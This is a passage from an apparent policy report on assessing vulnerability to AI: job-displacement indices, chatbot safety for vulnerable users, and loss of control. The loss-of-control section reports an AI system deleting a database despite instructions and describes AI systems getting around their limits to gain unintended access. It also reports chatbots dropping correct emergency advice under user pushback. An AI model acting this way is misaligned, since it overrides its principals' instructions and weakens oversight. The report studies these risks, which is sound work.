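Savings, skills, density and age are measured in different units, so Manning and Aguirre trim extreme values and convert each measure to standard deviations above or below the average worker's occupation. They reverse the sign for age, because a larger share of older workers lowers the score, and average the four measures with equal weights. Suppose an occupation is 0.8 standard deviations below average on savings, 0.6 below on skills and 0.2 below on density, and its share of older workers is 0.8 above average. Its mean is (−0.8 − 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.8) / 4 = −0.6. If 15% of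 workers are in occupations with a lower mean, its final score is 0.15.

The final score is a rank, so it has the same weakness as the rankings in the Australian trial. If every American worker lost half their savings, the scores would hardly change.

Manning and Aguirre use "adaptive capacity" for all four components, although disaster researchers would call savings "coping capacity" because they carry a household through the months without pay. Manning and Aguirre call an occupation vulnerable if it has high task exposure and low adaptive capacity.

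### Who looks vulnerable

The most exposed quarter of the workforce is 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million, or 4.2% of all workers in the sample, work in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If exposure and adaptive capacity were unrelated, the figures would be about 18.5 million and 9.3 million. The correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity is 0.50, so on average the workers whose tasks AI can do are better able than others to find different work.

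The occupations below all count as highly exposed.

| Occupation | Task exposure | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
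| Secretaries (except legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

By exposure alone, web designers would be a higher priority for help than secretaries, and financial analysts would tie with office clerks. Adding adaptive capacity makes the designers and analysts the lowest priority. A companion article, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), reports that about 86% of the 6.1 million workers are women. The group's share of local jobs is highest in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie and Springfield, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. The differences between places are small, though, with the share between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten local areas.

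The 6.1 million figure is sensitive to small changes in scores. The group contains only ten occupations, and three of them (office clerks, medical secretaries and insurance sales agents), with 3.8 million workers in total, are within three percentile points of the cut-off. If office clerks had scored 26 instead of 22, the total would have been 3.6 million. Receptionists, at 30, are just outside the group. Manning and Aguirre tried other measures of skill and age and other ways of combining the components, and clerical workers still stood out as vulnerable, but Manning and colleagues warn that results for single occupations are more sensitive to such choices. It is safer to conclude from the index that clerical workers are especially vulnerable than to rely on any particular count.

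Of the components of workers' ability to adapt, savings have the strongest correlation with exposure (0.59), followed by job density (0.43), while transferable skills have a weak one (0.23). So the finding that exposed workers can adapt mostly means that they have money and live near many employers. Money helps people pay their bills while they look for a job, but Manning and Aguirre found little evidence that it leads to better-paid work afterwards.

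### Who counts as exposed

Manning and Aguirre took their exposure scores from the 2023 study, which Manning co-wrote. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, rebuilt the scores to test how much they depend on the choices made in producing them. Seven openly available models rated 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, using a rubric updated for current AI agents. In the main versions, the models also received news and research passages about AI and facts about the workplace, and had to identify the step that takes most of a task's time.

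The most important choice was to give tasks that need further software a weight of 0.5. The receptionist's exposure would be 0.35 if those tasks counted for nothing and 0.75 if they counted fully. The number of Americans in occupations with exposure above 0.5 also depends on this weight.

| Credit for tasks that need further software | 2023 scores | New scores, uncalibrated | New scores, calibrated |
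|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half (the usual choice) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle this, because it depends on how heavily software that hasn't been built yet should count toward exposure today. Someone planning next year's retraining budget could reasonably give it little weight, while someone planning for 2035 could reasonably give it a lot.

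For the calibrated version, Mouchel and colleagues instead weighted the seven models so that the combined ratings came as close as possible to records of which tasks people use Anthropic's Claude for. Only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded use under the data's rules, so the ratings closest to zero fit best, and about half the weight went to the model with the lowest ratings.

In the calibrated version, 0.5% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in occupations with exposure above 0.5, down from 4.7% under the 2023 scores. In the highest-paid fifth, the share rises from 34.2% to 38.4%. A retraining programme that used the calibrated scores would therefore spend more of its money on well-paid workers. Mouchel and colleagues attribute most of the proportional shift to calibration, because Claude's users are concentrated in highly paid office work, and they recommend the uncalibrated version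 for describing what AI can do.

Office and administrative support jobs dominate Manning and Aguirre's vulnerable group, and their exposure scores are among those that fall furthest below the 2023 scores in the calibrated version. Office clerks score 50%, only four points above the cut-off for high exposure, so new scores could remove 2.5 million people from the vulnerable group. But the group might also stay the same, because the cut-off is set by rank and would move too.

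Changing the raters can affect exposure estimates as much as changing the rubric. Lund and colleagues describe a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 rubric, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Dominski and colleagues found that their three models gave different exposure levels but ranked occupations in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.9. Rankings of occupations are therefore more trustworthy than counts of exposed workers.

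### Freelancers in Nairobi

Both halves of the American assessment depend on American data, and Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, shows why they may not suit online freelancers in Kenya. In Latif's breakdown, unpaid work makes up about 35% of a freelance writer's workload there, including 12% for searching and bidding for jobs. Standard job descriptions rarely include these unpaid tasks.

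Latif scored the tasks of writers, virtual assistants, transcribers and software developers for how far AI could replace the worker, automate the task entirely or help the worker. The "disruption" score combines all three. The "vulnerability" score rises when AI can take over paid tasks and falls when it helps with unpaid ones, since Latif reasons that a freelancer who spends less time on bids has more time to earn.

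| | Disruption | Vulnerability, paid work only | Vulnerability, all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Virtual assistance | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Transcription | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Software development | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

It is doubtful that AI offsets unpaid work. A writer who can draft proposals twice as fast can send twice as many, but so can every competitor, and the number of jobs on offer stays the same. The workers Latif surveyed in Nairobi reported growing competition.

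Latif rates developers as the most vulnerable, whereas Manning and Aguirre put American web developers at the 97th percentile for adaptive capacity. The two results are compatible because Latif rates AI's effect on tasks and leaves out savings and other job prospects. The 97th-percentile figure should not be applied to a developer in Nairobi, because it reflects American household savings, urban density and occupational growth forecasts. Local job density also means something different for a person whose clients are all abroad.

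Latif's study is better evidence for this mismatch than for the scores. The 52 survey participants, 20 of whom also gave interviews, were not a random sample, and the fieldwork ended in July 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. GPT-4 produced the initial task ratings, which Latif adjusted by hand. The study also does not test the American indices on Kenyan workers.

### What the index assumes about losing a job

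The most common objection to exposure scores is that workers whose tasks are exposed to AI may not lose their jobs. If AI halves the time a task takes, an employer may cut staff, but it could also lower its prices and win more business, or give the staff new tasks. Manning and Aguirre agree, and say that neither exposure nor their own index can predict who will lose a job. They ask how badly these workers would be affected if they did lose their jobs. A government can prepare for such job losses without knowing how likely they are.

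This reply works for the adaptive-capacity scores but only partly for the group of 6.1 million workers. Manning and Aguirre identify that group by first selecting the most exposed quarter of workers, which makes sense only if exposure helps predict who will lose a job. This step excludes cashiers or drivers with equally poor prospects.

A harder problem is that the evidence behind the four components comes mostly from local events, such as one plant closing while similar employers nearby kept hiring. Manning and colleagues concede that when AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of jobs left may matter more than the qualities of the people looking for them.

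The skills component is the most at risk of being wrong. The formula for T_i counts a similar occupation as a destination even if AI threatens it too, and occupations with similar skills are likely to have similar exposure. Suppose secretaries could move easily into 3 million other office jobs and 1 million care jobs. If AI eliminates half of those office jobs, 2.5 million destinations remain, and another 1.5 million people are looking for work. The growth forecasts in the formula would capture this only if the forecasters had predicted it. An assessor could test how much this matters by giving less weight to highly exposed destinations. Financial analysts might then lose some of their lead over clerks, since many similar jobs are also exposed.

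Savings should be more reliable, because workers can use them to pay the rent whatever the state of the job market, until they run out. The robustness checks vary how Manning and Aguirre measure and combine the components, but every version relies on the same history of mostly isolated job losses, so the checks do not test what happens when many workers lose their jobs at once.

### What employment data show so far

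Dominski and colleagues used the main US labour force survey to compare employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. Among occupations with similar workforces, they tested whether employment grew less where exposure had risen more. For each additional 12 points of exposure, total employment was about 2% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of workers under 30 was about 8% lower, a larger difference than chance would be likely to produce. The same comparison for years before ChatGPT showed no such gap.

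Office and administrative support accounts for 42% of the estimated decline among young workers, though it employs only 13% of them. Computer occupations, where exposure rose most, account for 2%. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in the exposed occupations, so employers were probably hiring fewer young people rather than laying them off.

Whether AI caused this is unsettled, and Dominski and colleagues do not claim it did. Comparisons that end in 2025 show a decline of only 3 to 5%, and accounting for how common remote work is in each occupation reduces the 8% decline by up to half. An earlier study by Dominski and Lee, described by Lund and colleagues, did find lower total employment in exposed occupations, so the results have varied with the period and method. A Brookings review of research up to early 2026 called the evidence inconclusive, partly because job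 advertisements in exposed occupations had started to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

Exposure scores have a mixed record. They have not identified occupations that shrank overall. But when Dominski and colleagues replaced their own scores with the 2023 scores, which predate the job losses, they found a slightly larger decline among young workers, at about 10%. The decline is also concentrated in office support, whose scores Mouchel and colleagues lowered through calibration, so a low score for that work is not reassuring.

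The split between clerical and technical jobs supports Manning and Aguirre less than it appears to, because their index concerns what happens to people after they lose a job, and most of this change seems to have happened in hiring. The index's age component even conflicts with the pattern, since it gives lower scores to occupations with many workers over 55, while the people missing from these occupations are under 30. Unemployment did rise among college graduates in the more exposed occupations, by about half a percentage point per 12 points of exposure, although graduates aged 30 to 49 also gained jobs there.

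A direct test would be to follow people who have lost their jobs and check whether those from low-scoring occupations take longer to find work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) provides some of the data needed. Between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans who had held their jobs for at least three years lost or left them because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. By January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again. The summary breaks down the data by sex but not by occupation. With data by occupation, a researcher could compare former secretaries with former financial analysts, though the data would still exclude young people who never got an office job.

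## Assessing individual users

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to lose weight without a gym or a paid diet plan. It tells both of them to eat a little less, walk more, weigh themselves once or twice a week and measure their waist every two weeks. This is sensible advice for one of them, a healthy 40-year-old. The other is 17, has recently regained her weight after anorexia and is still in therapy. Weighing and measuring herself could trigger a relapse. The chatbot tells people with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional, but only after it has given all the instructions.

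The 17-year-old is an invented client in *Safe for Whom?* by Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), but a real chatbot gave the answer. Their second case is a 42-year-old gig worker with two children, an income of $18,000 a year, no savings and $3,500 of credit card debt, who asks what to do with a small inheritance. The chatbot suggests putting all of it in a savings account while he decides. Kempermann and colleagues point out that the card costs him more than 20% a year, while the savings would earn about 4%. On $3,500, that difference is about $47 for each month he waits. This case is weaker than the first, because the same answer next tells him to pay off any debt that charges more than 7 or 8%. Whether he loses money depends on whether he gets that far through a long answer full of terms like "CD ladder".

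### Scoring the same answer with and without the person

Kempermann and colleagues studied how much a safety score changes when the evaluator knows who is asking. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money, used language models to condense them into general questions, and chose six questions for each of eight themes, such as debt and drinking.

They then used Prolific, a site for paid research participants, to recruit professionals who had postgraduate degrees and said they had worked in health care or financial advice. For each theme, the recruits invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, described the risks unsafe advice would pose to them, and filled in 14 facts about each, including age, income, health and social network. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made each other worse.

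GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the user. OpenAI's o3 then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for the person described in a profile. It based the scores on the likelihood and severity of harm and the quality of the answer's safeguards.

| Average safety score | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
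|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance: Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health: GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health: Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with every model and in both subjects. The answers were identical, so testing the model alone could not have revealed the difference.

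The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because the judge's instructions partly caused it. The judge could subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. Even if the judge subtracted the full point every time, that would leave about 0.8 to 1.2 points of the fall unexplained, but the added point could account for all of the higher scores for low-vulnerability users. The instructions also rated generic safeguards as only "adequate", and a model that knows nothing about the user can offer little else. The professionals wrote each profile with the dangers of bad advice on that theme in mind, so the profiles may contain more hazards than real clients' lives do.

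Kempermann and colleagues read samples of the judge's reasoning and revised the instructions until the scoring looked consistent, but they did not check the scores against human experts' ratings on a large scale. They call the study exploratory and warn against relying on the exact figures. It covers only single answers, not conversations, and the three models are now more than a year old.

### When users say more about themselves

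Real users often mention their circumstances, which could make the answers safer. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from a profile to each question. In one version they started with the facts that ten professionals per theme had ranked most relevant to safe advice, and in the other with the facts that 100 regular chatbot users per theme said they would be most likely to mention.

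With five facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. The order of the facts made no significant difference because the two rankings largely agreed. On average, they shared 4.5 of their top five facts for health questions and 3.75 for finance questions.

The gap may have remained for at least two reasons. The five facts left out nine others, and the danger may depend on how all of them combine. The judge could also deduct points for the user's vulnerability, and the remaining gap is about as large as that deduction. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the better-informed answers were still unsafe or whether the judge gave them lower scores because the user was vulnerable.

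The agreement between users and professionals may also be overstated. The users ranked categories such as "health status" in the abstract, but a girl who wants to lose weight against her therapist's advice has a reason not to mention her anorexia. On a scale from 0 to 1, the professionals' agreement with one another was 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits. So a developer who wanted a chatbot to ask a few questions before giving advice would know what to ask about debt, but not about drinking or gambling.

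### Trials with real people

Measuring how chatbots affect people requires volunteers, because nobody in these profiles could follow the advice and come to harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early large trial at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive or "problematic" use.

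On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not rule out that the season or the holidays caused both changes. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, but this advantage faded with heavy use. Participants who talked about personal topics ended up a little lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic.

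People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study. The researchers did not assign the amount of use beyond the daily minimum, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more.

Several traits went with worse outcomes.

| Trait or attitude | What went with it after four weeks |
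|---|---|
| Stronger tendency to become attached to others | More loneliness |
| Avoiding one's own emotions | More loneliness |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | More dependence and problematic use |
| Greater age | More dependence |
| Being a woman | Less socialising than men |
| Trusting the chatbot more | More dependence and problematic use |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | Less socialising, more dependence and problematic use |

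Fang and colleagues present these links as exploratory. They measured trust and friendship only at the end of the study, so these could equally be causes or results of dependence. Loneliness at the start was the best predictor of loneliness at the end, which suggests that most people's loneliness changed little over the four weeks.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of 3,534 people in Britain. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. About 2,000 people talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and about 1,500 others had a single conversation.

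The warmer versions improved people's mood after a conversation, but had no discernible effect on emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. They did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so Kirk and colleagues think the emotional conversations may have taken up time without helping people, rather than harmed them directly.

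The trial also found signs of dependence. Over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one, one more person would show this pattern. The pattern is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis. Ordinary pastimes can be habit-forming too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion.

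Longer use may have different effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with people, though prediction alone does not show that the companionship caused the lower well-being.

These results don't show how people who are already ill are affected, because an average over the general population can hide serious harm to a few. If one participant in 100 got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would move by 0.01 standard deviations. The margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' estimate for emotional health was about ±0.05, so their trial would not have detected that change.

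### Simulated users in distress

Researchers can have a language model play a person with psychosis, since it would be unethical to assign real patients to a chatbot that might encourage their delusions. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) created 30 simulated users by combining five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for up to ten turns, which gave 810 conversations. Another model scored the chatbots' replies on 13 kinds of risk.

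Chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania, and their replies grew more worrying as conversations went on. They did better with healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things. So the chatbots' behaviour changed with the user, whereas the answers in Kempermann and colleagues' first experiment stayed the same. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, but xAI's Grok was the exception.

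Weilnhammer and colleagues also replaced the first seriously worrying reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies remained less worrying for at least the next five turns, so stopping the first seriously worrying reply could prevent later ones.

The AI judge's scores were checked against 488 ratings by 27 clinicians. The correlation was 0.49 between a clinician and the judge, and 0.41 between two clinicians. The judge was about as reliable as another clinician, but this is a modest standard because clinicians often disagree about how worrying a reply is. Checking *Safe for Whom?* against human ratings might run into the same problem.

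Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", meaning that real conversations contain further risks that they didn't test. Failure rates in ordinary use could still be lower than in the study, because the simulating model was told to steer the chatbot into a failure, which most users don't do, and the chatbots ran without the additional safeguards in consumer products. Two of the study's lead researchers work for Microsoft, one as an employee and one as a consultant, and Microsoft's chatbot was not among the nine tested.

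Other evaluations use different methods. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) isolates the effect of delusions by running two versions of a conversation for each of 30 invented people, who express the same distress in both versions but delusions in only one. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) compares what happens when a simulated teenager accepts or declines an offer of help. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested health chatbots already in use on WhatsApp with simulated patients. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly told the user to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the user played down the symptom without adding any new medical information. A real patient who is frightened of hospitals might also play down a symptom, and a test with a single question would have recorded only the chatbot's correct first answer.

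It is still uncertain how closely these simulated users resemble real ones. For *SAFE-Teen*, four clinicians compared candidate simulators using ten conversations. For *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients directly, a harder test. Even a conversation that convinces a clinician may differ from what patients write when they are alone.

### What companies and users report

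AI companies can see what users write. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many of the company's weekly users showed signs of three problems. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, noted that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put weekly users at 800 million.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | At 800 million users |
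|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warns that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in how they are measured can change the figures considerably. Some people also fall into more than one of these groups. The clinicians who rated its model's replies agreed with each other in 71 to 77% of cases.

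These figures measure exposure more than harm. Many of these people would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and someone who tells a chatbot about a suicide plan may get useful help. But people in distress seem especially likely to turn to AI. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have asked it for help with their mental health, including almost half of those in severe distress.

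Evidence of harm comes mostly from people who report it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey reports of mental-health harms linked to chatbots. Social isolation appeared in 57% of them, relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%. The reports show how bad the outcomes can be, but they can't be used to estimate how common those outcomes are, because people who weren't harmed had little reason to respond.

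### Comparing the evidence

| | Written profiles | Simulated users | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor learns | How dangerous an answer would be for a given person | How a chatbot treats such a person over a conversation | What happens to people |
| Realism | Detailed circumstances, but the person never replies | Replies adapt to the chatbot, but a language model writes them | Highest, though trials mostly recruit people in fair health and prescribe short daily use |
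| Cost | Some hours of professionals' time, then computing | Mostly computing, with clinicians to check samples | Hundreds or thousands of participants for weeks |
| Ethics | Puts nobody at risk | Puts nobody at risk, so it can cover psychosis and suicide | Requires consent and monitoring, and rules out deliberate exposure to serious danger |

Only studies of real users measure harm, but they give the weakest evidence about the people in most danger. Surveys can reach some of these people. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) recruited adults with recent suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other serious mental-health problems who had already used a chatbot for support. The researchers did not expose anyone to a new risk, but they relied on what participants remembered and were willing to say, and they could not include people too ill to answer a survey.

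Profiles and simulations are easy enough to repeat for every new model. None of these studies tests whether a chatbot with poor scores also leaves more real users worse off, and evidence that it does would make their results more convincing.

### Fixed groups or layers

All of these methods require the assessor to decide who is vulnerable. The traditional answer, which comes from the ethics of medical research, is a list of groups such as children, prisoners and people with mental disabilities. In the 2009 article *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability: Layers Not Labels*, the bioethicist Florencia Luna objected that labelling a group vulnerable suggests that everyone in it shares a permanent trait. Luna instead described vulnerability as layers that depend on a person's circumstances and can accumulate or be removed. For example, a woman living in a country that denies reproductive rights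 has one layer of vulnerability, and poverty adds another, but being a woman does not by itself make her vulnerable.

Layers fit the two opening cases better than groups do. The girl belongs to a protected group because she is 17, but the diet advice is dangerous because she is recovering from anorexia. It would also endanger a 30-year-old in recovery, but not most 17-year-olds. The gig worker belongs to no traditional group, and the advice to put money in a savings account stops being harmful once he has paid off his card. Similarly, Weilnhammer and colleagues found that simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally met little worrying behaviour, except when they also sought emotional dependence or help with a risky plan.

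The drawback is the number of combinations. Even if each of the 14 facts in Kempermann and colleagues' profiles had only three possible values, there would be 3^14, or about 4.8 million, different profiles to test. Luna later suggested dealing first with layers that tend to trigger others. An assessor could similarly start with combinations that professionals consider dangerous. Kempermann and colleagues did roughly this, but they then reduced each client to a label of low, medium or high.

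Groups are much easier to act on, because a company can build one version of its product for a group such as teenagers and test it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users to a teen version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A 30-year-old recovering from anorexia would get the adult version. An assessor who relies on groups will tend to miss such adults, though relying on layers instead may mean never finishing the testing. A group rule also makes sense for children, even where individuals differ, because most children have less experience and less power to protect themselves.

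### What the law bans

The EU's AI Act combines the two views. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban covers only systems whose objective or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Age defines a fixed group, while an economic situation is closer to a layer, since people move into and out of poverty.

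The ban would probably not cover the diet advice, because the chatbot gave a general answer without knowing who was asking, and that is hard to call exploitation. A companion app that makes users feel guilty for leaving is a more likely target. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps used guilt and similar tactics when users said goodbye. If such an app caused serious harm to a 14-year-old, the user's age would bring the case within the article. For a lonely 40-year-old, a regulator would have to argue that loneliness is a "specific social situation", although the Act's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. It might be easier to use the article's separate ban on some manipulative techniques, which applies whoever the user is.

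A regulator could look for exploitation by simulating lonely and contented users and checking whether an app treats them differently. The results would be evidence about the app's conduct, but the regulator would still need evidence of harm to people.

Most bad advice doesn't exploit anyone, so other laws may matter more than those against exploitation. Kempermann and colleagues argue that if the EU classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine under its Digital Services Act, OpenAI would have to assess serious harm to users' physical and mental well-being. They think this would require evaluations that distinguish between more and less vulnerable users.

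### The cost in privacy

To protect the girl from the diet advice, a chatbot would need information about her anorexia, which is among the most private facts about her. Some solutions need little or no data. The chatbot could put the warning about eating disorders before the instructions, or ask whether the user has ever had one, with the option not to answer. It could also search her earlier conversations for clues, but then the company would be storing and analysing health information about all its users. The company could use information about who is lonely or ill to keep people online as well as to protect them.

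Even a rule for a fixed group, such as teenagers, reduces privacy, because a company that estimates users' ages has to analyse adults too. It will also get some ages wrong.

Alerting someone else is more intrusive, and errors matter more. Suppose a detector finds 90% of users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a million users, about 1,500 (0.15%) show those signs. The detector finds 1,350 of them but also flags about 10,000 others, so only 12% of the people flagged show those signs. With a stricter detector that finds 60% and wrongly flags 0.1%, about half the people flagged would show those signs, but it would miss 600 people per million users. At ChatGPT's size in 2025, the first detector would flag about 9 million people a week. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of staff who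 read disturbing messages and cannot keep up.

OpenAI notifies parents only in certain high-risk situations, such as signs of possible self-harm, and describes the alerts as a way to inform parents while respecting teenagers' privacy. In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent without triggering an alert. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

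A high threshold would protect privacy and reduce false alarms, but explicit statements about suicide should be among the easiest signs to detect. If the testers are right, families who use the feature give up some of the teenager's privacy and get little protection in return. With more sensitive alerts, however, a teenager who expects the chatbot to tell a parent may stop mentioning the problem, and the chatbot could then neither detect it nor alert the parent.

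## Assessing vulnerability to loss of control

Loss of control means that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. By contrast, someone runs a fraud campaign or a chatbot that gives bad advice, and could stop it. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report*, but some others are broader. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include a brief lapse that someone corrects the same day.

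The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 40 scenarios to find out what researchers mean by "loss of control". Twelve were concrete enough to plot by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to stop. Eight of these were cases of "bounded" loss of control, in which people could contain the harm, though perhaps at great cost. The other four were "strict" cases, which are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. This split reflects only what people have written about, so it is not a forecast.

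Stix and colleagues count a failure as loss of control only if it causes enough economic damage for the US government to treat it as a national event. They call smaller failures "deviations", such as when an AI system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. In 2025, they knew of no real incident that had reached the threshold for loss of control.

### Why there is so little to measure

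Disaster researchers can learn from past earthquakes, but there are no past cases of loss of control to show which conditions make it worse. Assessors have to rely on scenarios, exercises and much smaller incidents.

The AI system may also change how vulnerable society is. The earlier hospital example treated attackers' skill and hospitals' resistance as separate quantities, but a system that gained access to a hospital's security controls could lower that hospital's resistance. A measurement taken beforehand would then overstate the hospital's resistance at the time people needed to rely on it.

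Gandhi and colleagues left loss of control out of SCAF because definitions of it were "underdeveloped". They pointed to early research that might fill the gap, including work on measuring human oversight, developers' internal use of their own models, and emergency response.

### The "state of vulnerability"

Under Stix and colleagues' definition, a society is in a "state of vulnerability" when an advanced AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause loss of control once a trigger occurs. The trigger is either misalignment, where the system's goals differ from what people intended, or an ordinary malfunction.

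This state can arise through people's decisions or through the AI system's own actions. A company might give an agent wide access to critical equipment because it misjudges the system, wants it to do more, or has to keep up with a competitor. An AI system might also get around its limits and obtain access that nobody meant to give it. The two can combine, since a system that starts with wide access has less left to obtain.

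The term covers more than "vulnerability" does in disaster research, because it includes the system's capabilities. Stix and colleagues nevertheless concentrate on the conditions around the system, since researchers do not agree on which capabilities would be enough to cause loss of control, or at what level. They recommend examining three conditions:

- **Deployment context** is the system's task and the setting in which it works. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps select targets for the same army.
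- **Affordances** are what the system can reach and use, such as the internet, an email account or a cloud computing service.
- **Permissions** are what it may do with them. An agent with access to a social media site might have permission to read posts but not to publish any.

Developers and their customers can limit all three today. Stix and colleagues expect these limits to weaken over time, because more capable agents will be more profitable to use in sensitive settings and may persuade people to give them more access. They conclude that society will probably reach a state of vulnerability, and that loss of control would then very likely follow at some point. They argue that even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could guarantee that a system would never malfunction.

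The second step of this argument is weaker than the first. One example of a malfunction that Stix and colleagues give is an older language model that explained the word "distribute" when users asked about an unrelated string of characters. Few faults of this kind would lead to a catastrophe, even in a system with wide access. Whether a sufficient trigger occurs "at some point" also depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of one were 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. But if better safeguards halved the yearly chance every year, the total would never exceed 4%, however long people used such systems. Stix and colleagues do not estimate these probabilities, so their argument supports taking precautions but cannot establish that loss of control is nearly inevitable.

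### Questions an assessor could answer today

An assessor can find out how much an institution has already handed over to AI agents without settling that dispute. The table applies the three conditions, along with questions about emergency response, to an imaginary water company.

| Question | What to check | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Where do agents work, and what would fail with them? | A list of all agents, including those inside purchased software | One agent schedules repairs; another adjusts the pumps that supply 300,000 people |
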